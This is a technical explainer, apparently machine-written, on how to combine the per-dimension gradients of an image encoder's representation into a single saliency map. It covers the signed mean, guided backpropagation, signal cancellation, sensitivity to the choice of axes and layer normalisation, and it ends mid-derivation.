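# Gradient saliency for learned image representations: how to combine the gradients of many dimensions into one map

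## What gradient saliency needs and what a representation lacks

Gradient saliency methods find which pixels of an image most influence a number that a neural network computes from it. They produce a saliency map, an array as tall and wide as the image, with a score for every pixel. Researchers first built such maps for image classifiers, whose outputs have names like "greyhound" and "soup bowl". Many of today's vision networks have no named outputs. They turn an image into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which other software uses to search or sort images. Each number has its own gradient map, so a vector of a thousand numbers gives a thousand maps, and it is not obvious how to combine them.

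### Saliency for a class score

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, set out the recipe that most people still mean by the word. Their network had learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs to tell 1,000 classes apart, and for any image it output 1,000 scores, one per class. They begin with an easy case. Suppose the score of class $c$ were just a weighted sum of the pixel values, $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$. Then the size of each weight would give the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but close to one particular image $x_0$ a weighted sum approximates it (the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights in that approximation are the partial derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels:

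$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

Backpropagation, the same algorithm that computes derivatives during training, finds all of them in one run from the output back to the input. A colour image has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, so this gives three derivatives per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues drop the signs and keep the largest of the three:

$$M_{ij} = \max_{k \in \{R,G,B\}} |w_{ijk}|$$

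A pixel with derivatives 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 gets the score 0.5, the largest of the three magnitudes. Taking the maximum is a convention, and averaging the magnitudes would also give one score per pixel, but any gradient map of a colour image needs some way to combine the three derivatives. The sign of a derivative shows whether raising the colour value raises or lowers the class score. Dropping the sign makes sense when the question is only how much influence a pixel has.

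Simonyan and colleagues tested whether high saliency scores fall on the object by entering a localisation contest, where the task was to draw a box around it. They took the pixels above the 95th percentile of saliency as samples of the object's colours and those below the 30th as samples of the background's, used a colour-based segmentation program to classify the remaining pixels, and drew a box around the resulting object region. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. That is a respectable result for a network trained on class labels alone, without boxes, though it is partly due to the segmentation program.

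The method is still in use. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 13 methods run on eight networks, some of them vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The paper's formula is the absolute derivative of a target class's score, so someone still has to choose the class.

A saliency map measures the effect of a very small change to each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues write that the derivative indicates which pixels "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most". People tend to read the map as showing what would happen if a pixel were removed. The two effects differ even for a weighted sum, where the derivative is the weight $w_i$ but setting pixel $i$ to zero changes the score by $w_i x_i$. A pixel that is already black can therefore have a large weight even though removing it has no effect.

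Deep networks add a worse problem. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* borrows an example from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, in which a unit's output is the sum of two inputs until that sum reaches 1, and stays at 1 from there on. Set both inputs to 1. Nudging either of them changes nothing, so both gradients are zero, yet setting both to zero takes the output from 1 to 0. (Removing only one of them also changes nothing, so taking inputs out one at a time would not help here.)

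Measuring the effect of removing part of an image takes a different kind of experiment. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of an image and watched the classifier's output. This method requires choosing what to put in the covered area. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists an all-zero input, the population average, a random training example and a blurred copy among the usual choices. A gradient needs no replacement, but it holds only for images very close to the original.

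### Encoders and their representations

An encoder is a network $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a vector $h = f(x)$, called the representation, which has $D$ components, or dimensions. Removing the last layer of a trained classifier leaves an encoder, but many recent encoders come from self-supervised training, which needs no labels. Developers train a network on a task whose correct answers come from the images themselves, then keep the part that produces $h$.

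SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, is a good example because its training task is simple. It alters each image in a batch of $N$ twice, by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring, which gives $2N$ pictures. The encoder turns each picture into a representation $h$, and a small network called the projection head turns $h$ into a shorter vector $z$ of 128 numbers. Training adjusts both networks so that the two $z$ vectors from the same original have a high cosine similarity relative to their similarities with the $z$ vectors of the other $2(N-1)$ pictures in the batch (8,190 at the default batch size of 4,096). Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

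After training, Chen and colleagues discard the projection head and keep the encoder. When the encoder is ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, $h$ has 2,048 dimensions. The training objective compares whole vectors, and no term in it ties any single dimension to something a person could name.

Another training method is reconstruction, in which the training program hides parts of an image and the network fills them in from the rest. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, trained an encoder this way on 2 billion web images. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, combined several self-supervised objectives and trained on a curated set of 1.689 billion web images along with other collections. Their largest model has 4,096 dimensions, and they intend it for tasks from object detection to satellite mapping, with no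 further training of the encoder.

People want to explain $h$ itself because one encoder may serve dozens of purposes, several of which never involve a class score. One is image retrieval. *DINOv2* (Oquab et al., 2023) ranks the images in a database by the cosine similarity of their representations to that of a query, for landmarks and for museum artworks. If a photograph of a cathedral brings up the wrong cathedral, it would help to know whether the façade or the crane next to it affected the vector more. Face matching works on the same principle, and someone who has been wrongly matched would want to know whether the match came from the face or from the glasses. In clustering, a program groups images whose representations lie close together. *RELAX* (Wickstrøm, Trosten et al., 2021) points out that users then had no method for finding which features characterized a group's members.

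Wickstrøm and colleagues also want explanations in order to compare encoders, since two encoders can reach the same accuracy on a benchmark using different features. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni and colleagues trained the same model on four different sets of images. With a simple classifier on top, accuracy on ImageNet, the usual classification test, ranged only from 84.8% to 87.2%, but scores for retrieving Paris landmarks ranged from 63.3 to 85.9. So the training images changed the representation a great deal, but we can't tell from either score where in a picture the change lies.

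Maps can at least show that such differences exist. In *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) compared four encoders for handwritten digits. One was trained to reconstruct images, one to denoise them, one to fill in missing parts and one to classify them. Using a method related to gradient saliency, they made one map per encoder for each test image and correlated the maps. The average correlations were between 0.31 and 0.44, which they compare to the agreement between where two people look in the same picture. But to make those maps, they already needed a way to reduce many dimensions to one.

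### The Jacobian and what it costs

For each dimension $d$ of the representation there is a gradient with respect to the pixels, exactly as there is for a class score. Stacking these per-dimension gradients gives a table, the Jacobian:

$$J_{dp} = \frac{\partial h_d}{\partial x_p}$$

The Jacobian has one row per dimension of the representation and one column per pixel value. For ResNet-50 and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size that Wickstrøm and colleagues used, it has 2,048 rows and 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 columns. That is about 308 million entries, or 1.2 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, for a single image. Arranging a row in the shape of the image and reducing its three colour channels to one gives a saliency map for that dimension. A classifier's Jacobian has one row per class, and class saliency uses the row for the class of interest.

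Backpropagation does not hand over this table. It starts from a single number, so one has to make a single number out of $h$ first. Choose a weight $u_d$ for every dimension and add up: $g(x) = \sum_d u_d f_d(x)$. The derivative of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the derivatives, and one run of backpropagation, a backward pass, therefore returns

$$\nabla g(x) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} u_d \, \nabla f_d(x) = u^\top J$$

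This is one image-sized array, the weighted sum of the rows of $J$, and the rows are not available separately. Setting $u_d = 1$ and all other weights to 0 gives row $d$ alone. Repeating this for every $d$ gives the whole table and takes $D$ backward passes, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains. The neural-network library PyTorch has a function for this, `jacrev`, which the PyTorch tutorial builds by feeding in one such weight vector per output. The function handles the vectors as a batch, which saves time on suitable hardware, but it still does the arithmetic for all $D$ rows.

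(Differentiation can also run forwards, from input to output. One forward run gives a weighted sum of columns instead of rows, so the full table would take 150,528 runs rather than 2,048.)

A single backward pass takes little compute. *A Review of automatic differentiation and its efficient implementation* (2018) gives an upper bound of about four times the number of operations needed to evaluate the network once. Two thousand passes are tolerable for one photograph, but a study of a thousand photographs would need two million. The ways of combining the rows therefore fall into two groups according to how much compute they need. If a rule only adds up the rows with weights known beforehand, one pass is enough, and the map takes no more compute than a class saliency map. If the rule has to change individual entries before adding them, for example by dropping their signs, it in general needs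 the full Jacobian.

### Why nobody can simply pick a dimension

Choosing a row is easy with a classifier, because the user knows what each score means before computing any gradient. Crabbé and van der Schaar give the example of a prostate cancer model with two outputs, the probability of death with treatment and without it. A doctor can ask for an explanation of either probability or of the difference between them, which is the effect of the treatment. The axes of a representation have no such labels. Simonyan and colleagues noted this difference in 2013. Their network had learned from labels, so they knew which output belonged to which class. Earlier researchers working with an unsupervised network had needed a separate set of annotated images to find the unit that responded to a given class.

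Choosing the largest component of $h$, much as one takes the highest class score, gives a map of what influences that component, but the user still doesn't know what the component represents. One could also look at the maps for all components. *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations* (Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari, 2022) starts by treating each component as a separate output, but concludes that nobody can examine the maps one by one when there are hundreds to thousands of dimensions.

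Saliency maps can be hard to read even when a network is designed to make each dimension represent one property of the image, such as the position or size of a shape. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested this with variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. Their networks used only three dimensions for handwritten digits and six for simple shapes, few enough to inspect. For each kind of image, they trained 120 networks and selected the one whose maps overlapped least. In the selected networks, a dimension that was sensitive to one image could still be insensitive to a very similar one, and the maps of several dimensions would highlight the same part of an image.

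Stronger pressure towards separate dimensions also did not reliably give more separate maps. As the pressure rose, the correlation between the maps of different dimensions tended to fall slightly for digits (rank correlation with pressure of −0.15) and to rise for shapes (0.43). Crabbé and van der Schaar offer a convincing explanation: a square's position and size are different properties, but both show in its edges, so the same pixels matter for both. These are toy images, and the maps came from Gradient Shap, a method that averages gradients over several inputs, so the result may not carry over in detail to plain gradients of a 2,048-dimensional encoder. Still, if single-dimension maps are hard to interpret when there are only a few dimensions, trained to be separate, there is little reason to expect clearer maps from thousands of dimensions without that training.

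If a user has a definite task, the task supplies the weights. Suppose a small model $\Theta$ turns $h$ into one score. By the chain rule, the gradient of that score with respect to the pixels is $\sum_d \frac{\partial \Theta}{\partial h_d} \nabla f_d(x)$, again a weighted sum of the rows of $J$. Bertolini and colleagues therefore regard the per-dimension maps as a basis of explanations for any later task. Without a task, somebody has to choose the weights or some other rule for turning the $D$ per-dimension gradients into one map. Any such rule is an aggregation. Wickstrøm and colleagues needed a gradient method to compare with their own technique, which masks parts of the image, and they used the most obvious aggregation, the plain average over all $D$ dimensions.

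## How to compute the average of the gradients

Wickstrøm and colleagues write their average as

$$S = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \nabla f(x)_d$$

and treat $S_{ij}$ as the importance of pixel $(i,j)$ for the whole representation. They wanted a gradient baseline because saliency maps are one of the most common points of comparison in the field, and they chose the mean as the "most straight-forward and intuitive approach". They claim no more for it than that. The derivatives keep their signs in this formula, so $S$ is a signed mean of the rows of the Jacobian.

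### One backward pass is enough

Taken literally, the formula needs one backward pass per dimension, or 2,048 for ResNet-50. But the weights are all $1/D$, which is known beforehand, and the sum of the derivatives is the derivative of the sum:

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \nabla f_d(x) = \nabla\left(\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} f_d(x)\right) = \nabla \bar h(x)$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average of the $D$ components of the representation. A program can therefore average the components first and differentiate once:

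```
# slow version: D backward passes
h = f(x)
S = 0
for d in 1 ... D:
    S = S + gradient(h[d], with respect to x) / D

# fast version: one backward pass
h = f(x)
m = mean(h)                           # a single number
S = gradient(m, with respect to x)    # same shape as x
```

The slow version is useful as a check, since both versions should agree on any image up to rounding error. To handle several images at once, the program can add up their average components and differentiate the total. Each image gets its own map, because the pixels of one image have no effect on the representation of another. This holds only in evaluation mode. In training mode, the batch normalisation layers of a ResNet rescale activations using statistics of the whole batch, so every representation depends on every image.

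The identity also shows that the map explains $\bar h$. We call the number whose gradient is taken the explanation target. In class saliency the target is the class score, and here it is $\bar h$, whose meaning depends on the encoder. In ResNet-50, the last convolutional stage outputs 2,048 non-negative activations at each position of a 7 × 7 grid, and the representation is the average of each channel over the 49 positions. So $\bar h$ is the mean activation of the entire stage, and the map shows which pixels, if changed, would make that stage more or less active overall.

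With some other encoders, $\bar h$ carries little information about the image. Many vision transformers end in layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the components from each component, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each. After the subtraction, the components average to zero for every image. If the learned scales were all equal, $\bar h$ would be the same number for every image and its gradient would be zero at every pixel, however much the representation itself varied. Trained scales differ, so the map is not zero in practice, but it reflects only the differences between the scales. It is therefore worth checking an encoder's last layer before using the formula.

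### A four-pixel example

Suppose an encoder has four dimensions and its input is an image of four pixels, which is grey so that there are no colours to merge. The table below gives an example of the encoder's Jacobian at that image, with the average of each column in the last row.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dimension 2 | −4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
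| Dimension 3 | 4 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Dimension 4 | −4 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Signed mean | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Brightening pixel 1 a little raises two of the four dimensions a lot and lowers the other two a lot. Brightening pixel 2 raises all four slightly. Pixel 3 raises two slightly and lowers two slightly, and pixel 4 has no effect.

The one-pass method gives the same answer. If the four pixels change by small amounts $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_4$, then dimension 1 changes by $4\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \delta_3$, dimension 2 by $-4\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \delta_3$, and so on down the table. The average of the four changes is $\delta_2$, so the gradient of the average component is (0, 1, 0, 0). Pixel 1 has the largest derivatives in the table, but they cancel, so its score is 0, the same as pixel 4's.

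### Where to drop the signs and merge the colours

Most methods for computing saliency maps take absolute values at some step, and the choice of step changes the result. Taking absolute values before averaging turns the example into (4, 1, 1, 0). Taking them after averaging gives (0, 1, 0, 0), which equals the signed mean here only because the signed mean has no negative entries. If the signs of all four dimensions are reversed, the signed mean becomes (0, −1, 0, 0), but its absolute value is still (0, 1, 0, 0). A plotting program that colours the lowest score blue and the highest red would then show the signed mean with pixel 2 in blue and the other three pixels in red, although only pixel 2 affects the average component. A test that selects the highest-scoring pixel in the signed mean would also pick one of those three instead of pixel 2.

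The order also affects the cost: one backward pass still suffices if the absolute values come after averaging, but not if they come before.

Colour images also require merging the derivatives for red, green and blue, and a pixel's score can depend on how and when this is done. Suppose an encoder has two dimensions, whose derivatives with respect to the three colours at some pixel are (3, 0, 0) and (−3, 0, 2). Averaging over the dimensions first gives (0, 0, 1), and the rule of Simonyan and colleagues, which keeps the largest magnitude among the three colours, then gives a score of 1. Applying their rule within each dimension first gives 3 and 3, which average to 3. If both steps are plain averages, the score is 1/3 in either order.

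Bertolini and colleagues merge the colour channels within each dimension before they merge the dimensions. Their scheme also covers maps at hidden layers, which may have hundreds of channels instead of three, and it enlarges those smaller maps to the size of the image. They suggest that plain averages could be useful in both steps when a later task supplies weights for the dimensions and the user wants to separate features that raise the task's score from features that lower it. Without a task, a positive derivative of $\bar h$ means only that the components increase on average.

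Wickstrøm and colleagues do not specify how to handle the signs of the gradients or how to combine the colour channels. Their formula has no absolute value and, according to a footnote, omits the colour channels for readability. The pseudocode in their paper is for the masking method. A natural way to fill the gap would be to average the dimensions in one pass and then keep the largest magnitude across the colour channels, but this is a guess. Anyone who reports such a map should state how they handled the signs and combined the colour channels.

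### Guided backpropagation

Wickstrøm and colleagues average the gradient maps from SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation in the same way. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The shortcut still works for SmoothGrad, with one pass per copy, but fails for guided backpropagation.

Guided backpropagation changes what happens at a rectified linear unit (ReLU), the component that outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Let $a$ be the unit's input when the network processes the image, and $R$ the signal that reaches the unit from above on the way back. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) sets out three rules for what the unit sends further down:

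| Method | Signal sent down |
|---|---|
| Ordinary backpropagation | $R$ if $a > 0$, otherwise 0 |
| Deconvolutional network | $R$ if $R > 0$, otherwise 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | $R$ if $a > 0$ and $R > 0$, otherwise 0 |

The deconvolutional network, an earlier technique by Zeiler and Fergus, projects a unit's activity back onto the image. Simonyan and colleagues showed that it does the same computation as backpropagation, apart from the ReLU rule. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the guided rule in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), after building a classifier without max-pooling, the layers that keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The deconvolutional network relies on the recorded positions of those values, and without them it produced no recognisable structure for the higher layers. The guided rule combines the ReLU rules of backpropagation and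 the deconvolutional network, and it gave sharp pictures with or without max-pooling. Springenberg and colleagues reasoned that a negative signal belongs to a neuron that lowers the activation under study, so blocking negative signals leaves the neurons that raise it.

The sharper picture from guided backpropagation is no longer a gradient, and Springenberg and colleagues call it an "imputed version" of one. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) and *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) both note that the method can miss inputs that lower the output. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* shows a more serious problem, which is that guided backpropagation essentially recovers part of the input image in a way unrelated to the network's decisions. It attributes this to the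 extra ReLU in the backward pass together with the local connections of convolutional networks. The analysis covers classifiers, but neither cause depends on class scores, so a crisp outline of a dog in an encoder's guided map may also be just a copy of the edges in the photograph.

The formula of Wickstrøm and colleagues for representations replaces each gradient with its guided counterpart:

$$S_{GB} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \nabla_{GB} f(x)_d$$

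Ordinary backpropagation multiplies the backward signal by numbers that depend on the image but not on the signal, so one pass on the average of several dimensions gives the average of their separate gradients. Guided backpropagation also sets negative signals to zero, so the result depends on whether the signals are averaged before or after this step. If a unit receives +2 from one dimension and −2 from another, applying the guided rule to each separately gives 2 and 0, which average to 1, whereas averaging the signals first gives 0.

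To show this in the four-pixel example, we have to specify the encoder's layers, because the guided rule acts within the network and the Jacobian alone does not determine its result. Suppose the encoder has a hidden layer of four active ReLUs, each of which copies one pixel, and the weights from this layer to the four dimensions are the entries of the table. Guiding each dimension separately removes the negative entries and gives the maps (4, 1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0), (4, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), whose average is (2, 1, 0.5, 0). Guiding the average component in a single pass sends (0, 1, 0, 0) to the hidden layer, where there are no negative entries to remove, so the result is again (0, 1, 0, 0).

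The guided map also depends on how the network is wired. Suppose the first hidden unit holds a constant minus pixel 1, instead of pixel 1, and the outgoing weights change sign and the offsets absorb the constant to compensate. Near this image, the encoder computes the same function as before, so its Jacobian is the same. But the guided rule now blocks dimensions 1 and 3 at that unit and lets dimensions 2 and 4 through, which changes the averaged score of pixel 1 from 2 to −2.

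A deep network applies the guided rule at every ReLU layer, so rescaling the one-pass result at the end cannot turn it into the average of the guided maps. The formula therefore takes $D$ backward passes. A program that switches on the guided rule and then differentiates `mean(h)` runs without an error but does not compute this average.

### The same sum in effective receptive fields

Researchers who study network architectures use nearly the same one-pass sum to measure how large a region of the image influences a position in a convolutional network's final grid of features. Each position depends on a limited region of the image, its receptive field. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) showed that pixels near the centre of this region have much larger gradients than the rest, so the region with real influence, the effective receptive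 field, is only a fraction of the theoretical one. Researchers still use maps of the effective receptive field, for instance in *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution* (2025), which examines networks that simulate how the internal structure of materials changes over time.

There are many channels at each position, so making such a map again means merging many gradients. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, average all $N_c$ channels at the centre of the 7 × 7 grid and take one gradient of the result:

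$$F = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{k} A_{44k}, \qquad G_{xy} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{z} \frac{\partial F}{\partial I_{xyz}}$$

Here $A$ is the grid of features, $I$ the image and $z$ the colour. For ResNet-50, $\bar h$ is the mean of such an $F$ over all 49 positions, so the signed mean for the representation is the average of 49 such gradients. Kim and colleagues then set the negative values of $G$ to zero for each image, so that positive and negative values from different images don't cancel, and average over a large set of images. For ResNet-50, a Gaussian fitted to the result has standard deviations of about 65 and 62 pixels along the two axes, while the theoretical receptive field is 427 pixels wide, larger than the image.

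*Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) describes a very similar procedure, which sums the central channels instead of averaging them, but it removes the negative values before merging the colours. If a pixel's colour derivatives are 0.6, −0.9 and 0, Kim and colleagues' order averages them to −0.1 and then sets the score to 0. The other order removes the −0.9 first and gives a score of 0.6. On a single image, the order can therefore determine whether a pixel's score is zero or positive.

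Both procedures remove negative values only after adding the channels together, so they cannot recover anything that cancelled between channels. This does less harm in a receptive field study, which averages over many images to find the extent of a region, than in a saliency map, which is meant to show which part of one photograph matters. Kim and colleagues note that a map from a single image is sparse and varies with the image.

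Kim and colleagues also found that the averaged maps of ResNets contain a checkerboard pattern, the same for every image, in which some pixels have much more influence than their immediate neighbours. It arises where filters of odd width move across the image two pixels at a time, because neighbouring filter positions then overlap on some pixels and not on others. When the researchers padded the filters to an even width and briefly retrained the networks, the checkerboard disappeared. Some of the fine texture in a ResNet's gradient map therefore comes from the layout of its filters rather than from the image.

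## What the average leaves out

In the four-pixel example, it is easy to see that the large derivatives of pixel 1 cancel, giving it a score of 0. With 2,048 rows, a reader would miss this, because a pixel whose derivatives cancel looks the same in the finished map as a pixel that has no effect.

### The all-ones direction

We can measure the loss by reading the Jacobian by columns instead of rows. Column $p$, written $c_p$, lists how much each of the $D$ components changes when pixel value $p$ rises slightly. It is a vector in the same space as $h$ and points in the direction $h$ moves. For pixel 1 the column is (4, −4, 4, −4), with length 8, and for pixel 2 it is (1, 1, 1, 1), with length 2. The same small change in brightness therefore moves the representation four times as far at pixel 1 as at pixel 2.

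The signed mean takes the dot product of each column with the all-ones vector $\mathbf{1} = (1, 1, \dots, 1)$ and divides by $D$:

$$S_p = \frac{1}{D}\,\mathbf{1}^\top c_p$$

So it measures how far $h$ moves along one particular direction. Any column splits into a part along the all-ones vector and a part $r_p$ at right angles to it, and by Pythagoras

$$\lVert c_p \rVert^2 = D\,S_p^2 + \lVert r_p \rVert^2$$

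The signed mean does not depend on $r_p$, which can point anywhere in the other $D-1$ dimensions. The split is 4 + 0 for pixel 2, so the mean captures all of that pixel's effect, and 0 + 64 for pixel 1, so it captures none. Pixel 3, with column (1, 1, −1, −1), moves the representation as far as pixel 2 does, but its split is 0 + 4, so its score is 0.

Bertolini and colleagues call this risk "signal cancellation". They point out that the derivatives {−1, 1, 0, 0} and {0, 0, 0, 0} both have a mean of zero, although only the second set comes from a pixel with no influence.

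Exact cancellation is rare in a real network, but partial cancellation can be severe. Suppose all 2,048 derivatives at some pixel have the same size $a$, and each is as likely to be positive as negative. Their average typically has a size of about $a/\sqrt{2048}$, or $a/45$. If 55% of them are positive, the average is $0.1a$, more than four times as large. A pixel's score therefore depends heavily on how evenly its derivatives split between positive and negative, and a pixel with small derivatives that mostly agree in sign can outscore one with large derivatives that split evenly.

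Encoders are insensitive to most possible changes to an image, and a good map should reflect that. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (2026) calculates that, to first order, ResNet-50's representation does not change along at least 98.6% of the dimensions of pixel space, because its Jacobian has only 2,048 rows for 150,528 pixel values. The signed mean leaves out much more, because it is the gradient of a single number, the average component, which to first order stays constant along all but one of the 150,528 directions. This means that up to 2,047 directions change the representation without changing its average component.

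What the average leaves out would matter little if the encoder responded strongly in only one direction and that direction lay close to the all-ones vector. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) gives some idea of how concentrated the response is. It estimates the largest singular values of the Jacobian, which are the factors by which the encoder stretches small changes in the directions it responds to most. It condenses them into an effective rank, which is 1 if a single value dominates and equals the number of values if they are all the same. For Barlow Twins, a self-supervised encoder whose training discourages correlated dimensions, these values are nearly equal, so no single direction can represent the others, whether it is the all-ones vector or a better choice.

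### Changing the axes changes the map

Which direction counts as "all ones" depends on the axes of the representation, and on which end of each axis counts as positive. Take the four-pixel encoder and reverse the signs of dimensions 2 and 4 for every image. Each representation keeps its length and any two keep the angle between them, so a search program that ranks images by cosine similarity returns exactly the same results as before. The Jacobian is now

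| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dimension 2, reversed | 4 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Dimension 3 | 4 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Dimension 4, reversed | 4 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Signed mean | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score has moved from pixel 2 to pixel 1. Other choices of signs give other maps:

| Reversed dimensions | Signed mean |
|---|---|
| None | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
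| 2 and 4 | (4, 0, 0, 0) |
| 3 and 4 | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| 2 and 3 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

All lengths and angles are the same across these four encoders, but three of the maps each highlight a different pixel and the fourth is blank.

Sign flips are a simple case of orthogonal transformations, which also include rotations. If a matrix $Q$ transforms the representation into $Qh$, the signed mean becomes

$$\frac{1}{D}\,\mathbf{1}^\top Q J = \frac{1}{D}\,(Q^\top \mathbf{1})^\top J$$

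The vector $Q^\top \mathbf{1}$ always has length $\sqrt{D}$, but a suitable $Q$ can point it in any direction. So for any direction, there is an encoder with the same geometry whose signed mean measures movement along that direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar argue that an explanation should stay the same under every orthogonal transformation, since none of them changes the geometry of the representation, and they prove that their method, which uses an inner product, meets this requirement. Reordering the dimensions does not change the signed mean, because an average does not depend on order, but sign flips and most rotations do.

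One can argue that the axes of a real encoder are not arbitrary. A ReLU outputs only zero or positive numbers, so reversing the sign of a ResNet-50 channel gives vectors that the network could never produce. The average activation is then a definite property of the network. This matters to a user who cares about activation, but not to one who compares images by cosine similarity, because reversing a channel's sign for every image leaves the similarities unchanged.

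In other encoders the axes are arbitrary. SimCLR's training objective compares the 128-number vectors $z$ only by their cosine similarity. If the projection head ends in a linear layer, as it does in Crabbé and van der Schaar's version, rotating that layer's output leaves the objective unchanged. The same is true of an autoencoder whose encoder ends in a linear layer, provided that the decoder undoes the rotation.

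Two backward passes through any encoder can test how much the signed-mean map depends on the choice of axes. The first differentiates the ordinary mean of the components of $h$, and the second differentiates their mean after each component is multiplied by a random sign. If the two maps highlight different parts of the picture, the signed-mean map depends on the axes at least as much as on the geometry.

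### Non-negative representations: total activation

Wickstrøm and colleagues assume in a footnote that the representations they study are non-negative, because they come out of ReLUs. For a vector without negative components, the sum of the components equals the sum of their absolute values, which mathematicians call the L1 norm. Therefore

$$S = \frac{1}{D}\,\nabla \sum_d h_d = \frac{1}{D}\,\nabla \lVert h \rVert_1$$

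so the map follows total activation, as it did for ResNet-50 earlier.

Total activation is a poor guide to what the representation encodes. For example, doubling a two-component representation from (3, 1) to (6, 2) doubles the total, but the cosine similarity between the two vectors is 1, so a retrieval system treats them as identical. Changing (3, 1) to (1, 3) leaves the total at 4, but the cosine similarity with the original is 0.6. A pixel that pushed the representation from (3, 1) towards (1, 3), raising one component as fast as it lowered the other, would get a score of 0.

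The total is not simply a measure of length either. If $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and the all-ones vector, then

$$\bar h = \frac{\lVert h \rVert_2 \cos\theta}{\sqrt{D}}$$

where $\lVert h \rVert_2$ is the ordinary length. The average component rises when the vector gets longer, and it also rises when activation spreads more evenly over the dimensions. It does not register which dimensions are active. An image that strongly activates channels 1 to 100 and one that equally activates channels 101 to 200 have the same $\bar h$, even if they have nothing in common.

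The masking method of Wickstrøm and colleagues compares representations by cosine similarity, partly on the ground that angles preserve the essential meaning in neural networks and magnitudes do not. Their gradient baseline, computed on the same encoders, uses the signed mean, which depends on the magnitude of $h$ and on only one angle, the one between $h$ and the all-ones vector. The two methods therefore explain different properties of $h$, so differences between their maps do not come only from using masking or gradients.

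### Layer normalisation removes the direction that the mean measures

For vision transformers that end in layer normalisation, as noted earlier, the signed mean reflects only the differences between the learned scales. Writing the step out shows which dimensions this favours. In the original design by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, the network processes the image patches together with one extra learned vector, the class token. The representation of the image is the final state of this token after layer normalisation. Let $a$ be the vector that enters this last step, $\mu$ the mean of its components and $\sigma^2$ their variance. The step first computes

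$$n_d = \frac{a_d - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}$$

with a tiny constant $\epsilon$ that prevents division by zero, and then outputs $h_d = g_d n_d + b_d$, where the gains $g_d$ are the learned scales and the biases $b_d$ the learned offsets.

*Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) shows that subtracting the mean from every component is the same as removing the vector's projection onto the all-ones direction. The last layer of the network therefore removes the direction that the signed mean measures, so equal gains would give a blank map, with or without a bias.

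Taking the representation from just before the layer normalisation does not solve the problem, because the average component is then $\mu$ itself. The map shows which pixels affect $\mu$, which the layer normalisation then subtracts.

For unequal gains, write $\bar g$ and $\bar b$ for the average gain and bias. Because the $n_d$ always sum to zero,

$$\bar h = \bar b + \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d} (g_d - \bar g)\, n_d$$

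Each dimension is weighted by the difference between its gain and the average gain. Suppose there are four dimensions with gains 1.2, 1, 1 and 0.8. Then $\bar h = \bar b + 0.05\,(n_1 - n_4)$, so the map reflects only the difference between dimensions 1 and 4. Dimensions 2 and 3 drop out because their gains equal the average, however much information about the image they carry.

*Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (Riechers, 2024) shows that, once the bias is subtracted, the outputs are always orthogonal to the vector with components $1/g_d$, as long as no gain $g_d$ is zero. The representation can therefore never move in that direction. When the gains are equal, this is the all-ones direction, so the closer the gains are to each other, the less the signed mean can capture.

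Now take an encoder in which all gains are 1 except for one dimension $k$, whose gain is 0.1. The other $n_d$ must add up to $-n_k$, so

$$\bar h = \bar b - \frac{0.9}{D}\, n_k$$

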